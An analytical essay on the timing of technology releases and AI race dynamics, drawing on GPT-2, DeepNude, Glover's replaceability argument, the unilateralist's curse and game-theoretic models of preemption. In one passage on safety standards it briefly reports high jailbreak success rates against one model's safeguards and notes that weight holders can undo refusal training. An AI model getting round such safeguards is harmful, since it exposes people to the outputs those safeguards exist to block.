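OpenAI tried withholding a model in 2019, when the stakes were lower. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of writing in plausible English. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released a version about a twelfth of the size and a paper on how GPT-2 worked, but withheld the full model and the training data. It worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the consequences.

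OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own version of the full model and would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He argued that a habit of caution would be worth having when more dangerous systems arrived. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

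Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, did publish theirs, on 22 August. They had rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description, adapted code from a similar model, and used about $50,000 of free computing from Google. They reasoned that many others could do the same, and that having the model would help people trying to detect machine-written text.

The copy therefore lagged the original by a little over six months. OpenAI released its own full model on 5 November, eleven weeks after the copy, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

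GPT-2 was easy to copy largely because OpenAI had published its method. Withholding the weights delayed others by about six months, the time it took two capable people to reproduce the model. The full release seems to have done little harm, so it is hard to say whether the delay protected anybody. The copy did no obvious commercial damage to OpenAI either. The company kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and went on to become one of the leading AI companies.

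### DeepNude

DeepNude was an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude image. An anonymous programmer began selling it for $50 in June 2019, with a free version that watermarked the results. He had trained it on more than 10,000 pictures, using an image-conversion method that Berkeley researchers had already published.

The news site Motherboard wrote about the app on 26 June, and the programmer withdrew it the next day. He said people were too likely to misuse it, and admitted that some copies would probably circulate anyway.

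DeepNude ran on its users' own computers, so people who already had the app could keep using it after it was withdrawn. Within days people were sharing and selling copies online, and in July the code-hosting site GitHub removed versions that others had reverse-engineered. Deeptrace, a company that tracked fake images, reported that the makers sold the software that month to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. In 2020 the same company, by then called Sensity, investigated a service on the messaging app Telegram that it believed ran on a version of DeepNude. Users of the service had publicly shared fake images of more than 100,000 women.

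DeepNude was copied within days because nobody had to rebuild it. Its maker changed his mind about four days after the launch and gained almost nothing by doing so. OpenAI gained six months because it held back its full model before anyone outside the company had it. A company can switch off a program that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that customers have downloaded.

DeepNude is also evidence that a weak first version can do much harm. Its images were often crude, but they could still humiliate people.

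### What holding back would buy

Someone who favors shipping first can accept this and still argue that a technology that is easy to copy is probably easy to invent too. If others would soon build the scanner anyway, the team achieves little by keeping it secret.

The objection to shipping first is sometimes right, but ease of copying isn't enough to establish it. The objection is strongest when a rival would take much longer to invent the technology than to copy it. The scanner team's nearest rival would need two years to build a scanner alone, but four months if it had one to take apart, so holding back keeps the technology out of the rival's hands for another twenty months. If the rival needed only five months alone, holding back would gain the team just one month.

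Mansfield's cost ratios give a rough idea of how much a release helps rivals. The release evidently helps them a great deal when copying costs 30% of what the original did, but may not help much when copying costs about the same. In AI, the effect seems to depend on whose progress one is worried about. Holding back Claude Opus 4.6 would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing an equally capable model on the same day, but it might have slowed a developer that learned from Claude's answers. DeepNude's maker told Motherboard that if he hadn't built the app, someone else would have done so within a year. Even by his own estimate, he could have spared people such an app for up to a year.

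Another reply is that the first mover can set standards that later versions follow. This is plausible for technical standards, because a copier gains customers by making its product work with what they already have. It is less plausible for safety standards, which usually require the copier to give something up. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. AISI explains that anyone who has a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Leahy followed OpenAI's example of restraint over GPT-2, but Gokaslan and Cohen did not, and one public copy was enough to make that restraint ineffective.

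A developer that relies on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, needs somebody else to build the better model first. This can make a lead more secure, because a follower can't overtake by imitation alone and the leader can restrict what the follower learns. But it also undermines the claim that the technology is coming anyway, because the more a follower depends on the outputs of the leader's model, the more responsible the leader is for how soon the copy appears.

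Leaders are already trying to lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and that developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. Scarce chips can also lengthen the lag, because even a developer with the full recipe needs them for training. Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases because American export controls make advanced chips harder to get. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. In the earlier illustration, a nine-month lead is worth 72, more than twice as much as a four-month lead but less than one year's profit.

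## Whether someone else would build it anyway

The replaceability argument assumes that if one builder steps aside, another will take its place. For example, if a rival is about to finish its own scanner, holding back changes little except who is first. People who work on dangerous technologies often reason this way. They would prefer that nobody built the technology, but they think somebody will, so they may as well do it themselves.

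### Eventually, soon or regardless

The argument conflates three claims: that someone will build the technology eventually, that someone will build it soon, and that someone will build it whatever the team does.

It is often true that someone else would eventually build a technology, but that does little to justify building it now. If a tool would otherwise arrive in forty years, a team that builds it this year takes away forty years in which people could have prepared. How soon a replacement would come depends partly on how many others are trying. Suppose each rival works independently and finishes such tools at an average rate of 0.2 a year. The expected wait is then five years with one rival and six months with ten.

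Even very useful technologies can take a long time to arrive. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection kills some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have refrained from human cloning without any explicit agreement. Grace picked these cases because something had held the technology back, so they aren't evidence of how often restraint works, but they do show that demand alone doesn't make a technology arrive soon. She also objects to treating a delay as worthless merely because it can't last forever.

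To say that a rival would build a technology anyway is to make a claim about what causes the rival to build it. Suppose two teams are each building a scanner only because they have heard that the other is. Although each team is right that the other is building one, it is wrong to think the other would do so anyway.

### The chemist who takes the job

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) imagines a scientist considering a job in chemical weapons research. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such work, but knows that someone equally qualified will take the job if he refuses. Glover takes this excuse for accepting the job seriously because he judges actions by their consequences, and refusing seems to make no difference. He also points out that the same excuse would cover working as a torturer, since somebody can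 always be found to do that job.

Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thinks the objection "What if everyone did the same?" fails once we describe the action fully. If every qualified scientist took a weapons job only when another would otherwise have taken it, the weapons would be no more advanced as a result.

Glover himself replies by looking for side effects. A scientist who takes the weapons job gives up more useful research, which the person he displaces may not do instead. He also makes weapons work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he refuses, he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects can also feed on themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too. A famous laboratory that enters a technology race might start a spiral by persuading investors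 that the race is worth entering.

Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job to slow the work down, doing just enough to avoid being fired. The weapons would then advance more slowly than if a keen replacement had the job. Glover warns that someone who deceives his colleagues every day may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

Some harms are caused by so many people that each person's contribution seems negligible. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes without lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one person's lunch. The same reasoning applies to the speed of a race. If a hundred laboratories together make a dangerous tool arrive ten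 years earlier, each is responsible on average for about five weeks of that.

Another reply is that a refusal might delay the work, even if someone else would probably take the job. Suppose one refusal in fifty leaves the weapons job empty for a year. Nobody knows in advance which one will, so each refusal has an expected delay of about a week. Kagan (2011) defends this way of counting small chances of large effects. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that it often fails, because one person's expected effect can be far smaller than the average suggests. If many qualified applicants are waiting, perhaps only one refusal in five thousand leaves the job empty for a year, and the expected delay is less than two hours.

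Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a family to feed and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. Others would refuse, on a principle Glover takes from Solzhenitsyn: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. Glover objects that refusing can keep one's hands clean while leaving other people worse off. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, points out that people who care about fairness may object to an action even if it burdens nobody. By that standard, a team that builds while its rivals hold back takes unfair advantage of their restraint, whether or not it changes the outcome.

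### When the most optimistic team decides

The more teams that could build a technology, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine *N* teams that all want what is best for everyone. Each can go ahead alone, and does so if it estimates that the project would do more good than harm. If the project is in fact harmful, and each team has a probability *p* of mistakenly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

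Suppose the project's true value is −1, and each team's estimate is off by a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single team has a 16% chance of judging the value positive and going ahead. The chance that at least one team does so is 58% with five teams and 82% with ten. The most optimistic team determines whether the project goes ahead, even if no team is greedy or especially careless. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

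The curse partly supports the replaceability argument. If one of the ten teams wrongly approves the project but holds back, there is still a 79% chance that at least one of the other nine will go ahead. With only one other team, the chance is 16%. But if a team learns that all nine others have considered the project and declined it, it can no longer argue that one of them would build it anyway. Their refusals are also evidence that its own estimate of the project's value is too high.

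Bostrom and colleagues suggest that teams share what they know, hold a vote, or demand a better expected result before acting alone. In one version of their model, where good and bad projects are equally common, a team should act only if its estimate of the project's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two teams, and 1 when there are four. Scientists have sometimes made such decisions together. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the moratorium held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975 to agree on guidelines. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when one party can block a project, as when a single pessimistic state can stop a treaty that needs every state's signature.

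Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their advice to defer to others. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to the other people with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasises this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures.

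Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often limit the curse. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because years of testing follow. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. A dangerous dual-use technology may well fall under all three.

### A careful team in a careless race

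A stronger version of the argument is that a careful team should build first because a careless one otherwise will. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, compares AI developers to people racing through a minefield where a single mine could endanger all of them. Those who run too fast may set one off, but if they go slowly, someone less careful may set one off instead. He hopes careful developers will together remain strong enough to contain the careless ones, partly by using safe AI systems for monitoring and defence.

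Whether a careful team reduces the risk by joining a race depends partly on how much the added competition makes everyone hurry. As a hypothetical example, suppose a careful team's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a careless team's has a 20% chance. If the careful team stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins, has an even chance of winning, and the winner stops the other team from building, the risk falls to 15%. But if the competition makes both teams hurry and raises the risk from each team's system by a third, the overall risk is 20% again.

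The result is worse if the winner can't stop the loser from releasing its system too. If the careful team's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the careless team's has a 20% chance, and the risks are independent, then the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, whichever team was first. By entering, the careful team has raised the risk from 20% to 28%. Its case for entering therefore depends on using its lead to block the careless system or protect people from it, and good sales alone don't let it do either.

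In July 2025, Karnofsky told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he rejects the common view of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If some developers race because they want to, a careful company can't expect them to stop just because it does. This motive strengthens the claim that they would build AI anyway, but it also makes them harder to contain.

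### The case for slowing down

Grace thinks that people call AI development an arms race too readily. In her simplest arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons at a cost of 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is always the better choice, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that if anybody builds, both players lose 10 in a catastrophe instead. One player's expected payoffs are now:

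| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −6 | −1 |
| Player refrains | −10 | 0 |

A player's best choice is now to do whatever the rival does. Building alone is worth −1 because the player gives up 1 to build and has equal chances of gaining and losing 10. With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. In between, the players can settle on both building or neither building, and they benefit from talking to each other.

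Grace also compares racing with working on safety. In one of her examples, AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of leaving the world permanently stuck with a mediocre outcome. The rival is racing as fast as it can and would make somewhat worse use of a victory. A player who puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning, but half of that work makes the rival's AI safer. Safety is still the better choice in this example. Grace doesn't claim that her models are very good, and the result depends on the numbers. If the rival ignored the safety research, for instance, there would be little reason to give up the race.

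A related dispute concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000. For years MIRI hoped that it or a similar group would build the first "Friendly AI", a system far more capable than people and reliably good for them. It now favours an international halt. In 2025, a critic who had opposed the plan since 2004 argued that it was a bad plan even given what people knew at the time, because a small team working quickly and in secret could not have checked its own work well enough. Cryptographers publish their security proofs for the whole field to examine, and some still turn out years later to rest on a false assumption.

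The critic also suspected MIRI of speeding up the race. One founder of the AI company DeepMind first heard of AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky, who later introduced the company's founders to an investor. A defender replied that MIRI had these effects by talking publicly about powerful AI, which it could have done without trying to build any, and that somebody would eventually build powerful AI anyway.

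Another participant thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, a team with a truly safe design might be right to go first. The critic rejected even this, because people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because when many teams consider joining a race to save the world from careless rivals, the teams that join are likely to be those that most overrate their own care.

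### When rivals would choose to stop

Governments can make the replaceability argument too. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States alone stopped developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two self-interested states would both choose to stop. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

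In the model, each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and a pausing state that wins has none. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, both suffer a cost of *C*. A state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

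Here *s* is the state's own level of safety, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, and *s′* is its rival's.

Suppose two equally capable states compete with *W* = 1, so that the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. With the paper's main settings, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%, and its expected payoff becomes 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Racing is therefore better than pausing if *C* is 1, when the payoff is about 0.57, but worse if *C* is 2, when it is about 0.45.

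When its rival races, a state will pause only if *C* is much larger. Pausing cuts the state's chance of winning safely from 42.5% to 18% but lowers the risk of disaster only from 15% to 12%, because the rival will probably win and may lose control.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

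Below the first threshold, both states race. Above the second, both stop without an agreement. Between the two, each will stop if it trusts the other to stop, as in Grace's game. If the model's measure of uncertainty doubles, the thresholds for *W* = 1 fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because the outcome then depends more on luck and racing does less to improve a state's chance of winning. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing to try to overtake it.

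If the loser can soon copy the winner's AI, *W* is small and there is less reason to race. But the loser may then lose control of its own AI, even if the winner was careful. Roussel and colleagues leave out this risk because they assume that the race ends when one state succeeds.

The model also assumes that someone will build superintelligence eventually. The two states' chances of winning add up to 100% even when both pause, so the "moratorium" is a slower race that one of them wins safely. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether states would accept a ban that left both without the technology.

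No one knows what value governments assign to *C*, either. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers and the creation of government AI safety institutes, though a government can set up a safety institute and keep racing.

### *Dreadnought* and the atomic bomb

In October 1905, Britain began building HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. It entered service in December 1906 and outclassed every other battleship afloat, including Britain's own, which outnumbered any rival's. Critics complained that Britain had made its existing fleet obsolete and given Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms.

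However, other countries were already working on similar ships. The Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had published the idea in 1903. The US Congress approved two battleships of this kind in March 1905, and Japan began one in May, though it completed the ship with a mixture of guns. Since all this happened before work on *Dreadnought* began, Britain had good reason to think that somebody would soon build such a ship whatever Britain did.

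Whether Britain had to be first is less clear. Germany's first comparable ship entered service in 1909, almost three years after *Dreadnought*. But Britain had caught up with a rival before. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched a larger one the following year, so its shipyards could probably have caught up again. Britain kept more dreadnoughts than Germany until war came in 1914, owing at least as much to its industrial capacity as to being first.

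The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, began largely from fear that Germany would get one first. Bostrom and colleagues describe how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first resolved to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off Britain's bomb project, though a 1940 memorandum by the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did at least as much to start it.

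The fear was reasonable in 1939, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg in November 1944 that showed how little progress Germany had made. Rotblat left the project around the end of that year, and came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively. Most of his colleagues stayed and tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

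Physicists had also tried to keep their work from helping Germany. Grace describes how Leo Szilard and others arranged to withhold nuclear research from publication while preserving the authors' claim to have been first. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. The Americans had been racing Germany, which was never close to a bomb, but their work helped the Soviet Union get one sooner. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a design that spies had obtained from the Manhattan Project.

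## When competitors rush and when they wait

Fear of Germany sped up the Manhattan Project even though Germany was barely competing. When two competitors really are close, they can push each other into moving so early that the first mover ends up no better off than the second. In other cases, each prefers to wait for the other to go first. Economists have studied both situations, mostly with models of two firms deciding when to release a product or adopt a technology.

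### How a race uses up its prize

Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would, to act before a rival. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each build a security scanner, and building one gets cheaper every month. If A knew that B would not go first, it would wait until month 60 and make a profit of 100. Building earlier would reduce that profit by 2 per month, because the scanner would cost more to build. The company that goes second waits until building is very cheap and makes a profit of 40, no matter when the first scanner came out.

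If A plans to release in month 60, B can release in month 59 and make 98 instead of 40. A expects this, so it would rather release in month 58 and make 96. B would then prefer month 57. This continues back to month 30, when going first is worth 100 − 2 × 30 = 40, the same as going second, so neither company wants to release earlier.

One company therefore releases in month 30 and the other follows later, and each makes 40. Without the threat of preemption, they would have made 140 in total. They spent the other 60 on building the scanner thirty months too soon. Hospitals get the scanner earlier, so the public may gain even though the companies lose.

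Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved a general version of this result for two firms. The result depends on the firms being able to watch and respond to each other. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, contrasts it with an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, in which firms commit to dates at the start and the first mover keeps its advantage. Jumping ahead is pointless in Reinganum's model because a rival committed to month 60 will release then anyway, so a company that releases in month 59 is alone for only a month. A rival that can change its plans will wait for costs to fall once it has been beaten, which leaves the first mover alone for much longer.

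Fudenberg and Tirole also show that two firms that can respond to each other don't always race. If a firm gains little enough by preempting the other, both can adopt late and together. For example, if A and B could each make 70 by releasing together in month 80, and releasing first would never make either more than 65, neither would release early. With more than two firms, the profits from going first and second need not be equal.

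An equally capable rival can force a company to give up the profits from its lead in order to stay ahead. In the example, the first mover gives up 60 this way. Preemption therefore undermines one common reason for wanting to be first, a careful company's hope of spending those profits on testing.

The easier the scanner is to copy, the less the companies race to build it early. If copying is hard and the second company makes only 20, the race pushes the first scanner to as early as month 20, and both companies make 20. If copying is easy and the second company makes 80, the race pushes it only to month 50. If the second company would make more than 100, neither company races. Easier copying would usually also reduce what the first company makes, which weakens the race further.

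### When going second pays

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, waiting makes a technology cheaper to adopt but no better. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, consider a product that keeps improving until its maker releases it. They find that competition can lead either to the usual race or to what they call "maturation," in which one firm releases a crude product and has the market to itself for a while, and the other keeps working and later releases a better one.

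In the maturation outcome, the second firm makes more money. The first firm still does as well as a first mover can, because it releases on the date it would have chosen if nobody could beat it to market. It might prefer to be second, but it can't make its rival go first.

Maturation is more likely when customers differ widely in how much they will pay for quality. A small clinic might buy a crude scanner that a large hospital would refuse, so the two companies needn't fight over the same customers. In Dutta and colleagues' example, the most demanding customer values quality five times as much as the least demanding, and once both products are on sale, the better one earns nine times as much a year as the cruder one. A race is more likely if customers all want much the same thing, or if they are reluctant to switch from the first product they buy.

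Dutta and colleagues also argue that an established company may go first. A crude new product would take sales from its existing one, so the company would release such a product later than a newcomer would. The newcomer can show that it means to wait by letting its own best date for a crude release pass, and the established company then has to go first.

The model fits AI imperfectly. In the model, each firm releases once, and the technology improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. AI companies release new models every few months, and an early release can bring in data and money that help build the next one.

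A firm may also wait because it doesn't know whether the technology works. Suppose a new technology has a 60% chance of earning its user 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10. Adopting it at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A firm that first watches another firm try it for a year can avoid adopting it if it fails. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, or 5.4 if the delay reduces this by a tenth. Each firm would rather watch, but if they all do, none of them learns whether the technology works. Hoppe describes a model of this kind by Mariotti in which there is some chance that no firm ever adopts. Her own model, published in 2000, adds such uncertainty to the rivalry between two firms, and the second firm can gain the advantage by learning from the first.

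Companies sometimes wait a long time to adopt a new technology. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but Hoppe notes that the first major American producer didn't adopt it until 1964. The furnace accounted for only 12.2% of American steel capacity by 1968, and 80% by 1980. Producers may have been waiting to learn from one another, but Hoppe's survey also offers another explanation, that they were waiting for the furnace to improve.

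### Three small games

Racing and waiting can both be sensible responses to a rival. The games below illustrate this with invented payoffs. In each, two identical companies choose at the same time whether to release a product now or wait.

| Game | Each, if both wait | Lone entrant | Lone waiter | Each, if both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing game | 10 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Trust game | 10 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
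| Waiting game | 8 | 7 | 12 | 10 |

In the rushing game, a company does better by entering whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, the company gets 12 by entering and 10 by waiting. If the rival enters, the company gets 6 by entering and 4 by waiting. Both therefore enter and get 6, though each would have got 10 if both had waited. A promise to wait isn't enough, because each would gain by breaking it. A penalty of 3 for entering early would make waiting the better choice in both cases, because a company that entered would then get 9 if the rival waits and 3 if the rival enters.

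In the trust game, a company wants to do whatever its rival does. The outcome is stable if both wait or both enter, but each company gets half as much if both enter. If a company thinks its rival will enter with probability *q*, entering is worth 9 − 4*q* on average and waiting is worth 10 − 7*q*. It should therefore enter if *q* is above one third, so it may have to rush even if it thinks its rival will probably wait. Here the companies need reassurance more than penalties, and inspections that let each see what the other is doing might be enough.

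In the waiting game, a company does better by waiting whatever its rival does, because it can learn from the rival's experience. Both companies therefore wait and get a payoff of 8 each, although each would get 10 if both entered. A subsidy of 3 for going early would lead both to enter. These payoffs cover only the companies, and if the product is dangerous, the public may be better off when neither enters.

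### Releasing a product that may be unsafe

All three patterns appear in the model by Choi and colleagues, where two firms have each developed an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product in the first of two periods or wait until the second. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period when it is the only one on the market. An unsafe product causes a disaster as soon as it is released, and its maker has to pay damages, which usually cover only part of the harm.

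A firm that releases early finds out whether its product is safe and withdraws it if it isn't. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which never flags a safe product as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one. It can also learn from its rival's release, because the two products are often built in similar ways and if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

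Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, the damages are 1, and the beta test is perfect. An early release then has an expected loss of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 in the first period. The firms would learn nothing from it that they wouldn't learn from the test, so together they would earn most by waiting. But each firm also has to consider the value of a lead. If the products are either both safe or both unsafe, the firms have a 45% chance of ending up in competition. A first mover that keeps 80% of the market instead of half then has an expected gain of 0.45 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.135.

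| Market share the first mover keeps | Value of the lead | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.135 | Both release early |
| 70% | 0.090 | Both release early or both wait |
| 60% | 0.045 | Both wait |

At 80%, the lead is worth more than the expected loss of 0.10, so both firms release early. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Neither firm gains a lead, and each earns 0.175 instead of the 0.225 it would have earned if both had waited.

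At 70%, the lead isn't worth the loss if only one firm releases early. But if both do, they split the market and therefore the expected loss, which is then only 0.05 each. A firm that expects its rival to release early will therefore do the same. Choi and colleagues attribute this race to fear of missing out, which in their model greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms release too soon.

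Similar products make a race more likely. If the two risks were independent, the chance that both products were safe would be about 20%, and a lead with an 80% market share would be worth about 0.06. The firms would then race only if they expected each other to. Copying probably makes products more alike, since a copy may inherit the original's flaws. Copying may therefore shorten leads while giving firms more reason to race for them.

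Firms can also earn less by being too cautious. Suppose the products are again either both safe or both unsafe, but the chance that they are unsafe is 60%, the test catches only three in four unsafe products, and a first mover keeps 60% of the market. If both firms released early, each would earn 0.10, because they would learn whether the products were safe and avoid releasing an unsafe one later. But if only one releases early, it earns 0.04 and the one that waits earns 0.16. Both therefore wait, as in the waiting game, and earn about 0.07.

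"Too cautious" here means only that the firms earn less than they could. If users gain as much from a safe product as its maker does, early release in this example benefits society only when an unsafe product does less than about 2.4 units of harm in total, or 2.4 times the damages. If the harm could be catastrophic, the firms' reluctance to go first protects everyone else.

As the chance of disaster rises, firms in the model first race, then become too cautious, and finally reach a point where waiting suits everyone. When both periods count equally and damages equal one period's profit, neither firm releases early once the chance that the product is unsafe exceeds about 73%, however valuable the lead. Races are therefore most likely when firms think the danger is moderate. A firm that underestimates the danger may race when it would otherwise have waited.

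Choi and colleagues suggest making firms pay more when their products cause harm and reducing first-mover advantages, for example by supporting open-weight models. Reducing those advantages would weaken the reason to race, but their model of two firms includes only disasters caused by releasing faulty products. It leaves out people who would misuse a freely available product. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further harm, which was not true of DeepNude. If withdrawal doesn't prevent further harm, finding out early that a product is unsafe helps much less.

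### Separating the wish to win from other causes of haste

Companies can move too fast even when there is no prize for being first, because much of the harm they risk would fall on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much of the haste comes from the prize and how much from the harm that falls on others. The paper models three equally capable AI laboratories during a dangerous period that begins when AI can do the engineering in machine-learning research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

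Each of the three laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Going slowly gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

The laboratories have three reasons to hurry. The first is impatience, since later profits are worth less. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality: each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, because the rest of the loss would fall on its two rivals. The third is a commercial prize worth half of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Finishing early raises a laboratory's chance of winning this prize. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three are level.

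Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a laboratory to accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. A reduction of 0.25% would be enough if one rule set the pace for every laboratory, but a laboratory choosing its own pace would require 8.3%. Of that 8.3%, impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.5, and the prize for about 7.5.

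The table gives the results when racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The 37-month figure comes from putting Gan's numbers into his formula for the length of the period.

| Conditions | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary race | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize, but each laboratory counts all the danger its speed creates | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for being early | 55 months | 12% |
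| One rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the reward for being early from the ordinary race lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, or 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the laboratories already count all the danger they create, removing the reward lowers the risk by only 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The order matters because the reward and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reward to make a given speed worthwhile. Averaged over both orders, the reward accounts for 65% of the gap.

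If the full-speed race has only a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the three figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%. On average, the hazard externality then accounts for more of the danger than the prize does. Removing the reward for winning would still help a lot, but wouldn't be enough to make the laboratories careful.

These numbers describe a scenario and depend heavily on how Gan sets it up. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, then makes the contest strong enough to produce that share. Impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain such a fast race, so Gan attributes the rest to the prize. If the dangerous period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest produces the assumed race. The common rule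 is also extreme, since it cuts research to 0.06% of computing power, and the laboratories in the model earn no revenue from customers in the meantime.

When one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down only somewhat, and this finding may be more useful than the exact percentages. If one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound everybody.

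Extra safety work also achieves less in a race. If every laboratory uses 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the race gets faster and research rises to 75%. The risk still falls, but only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

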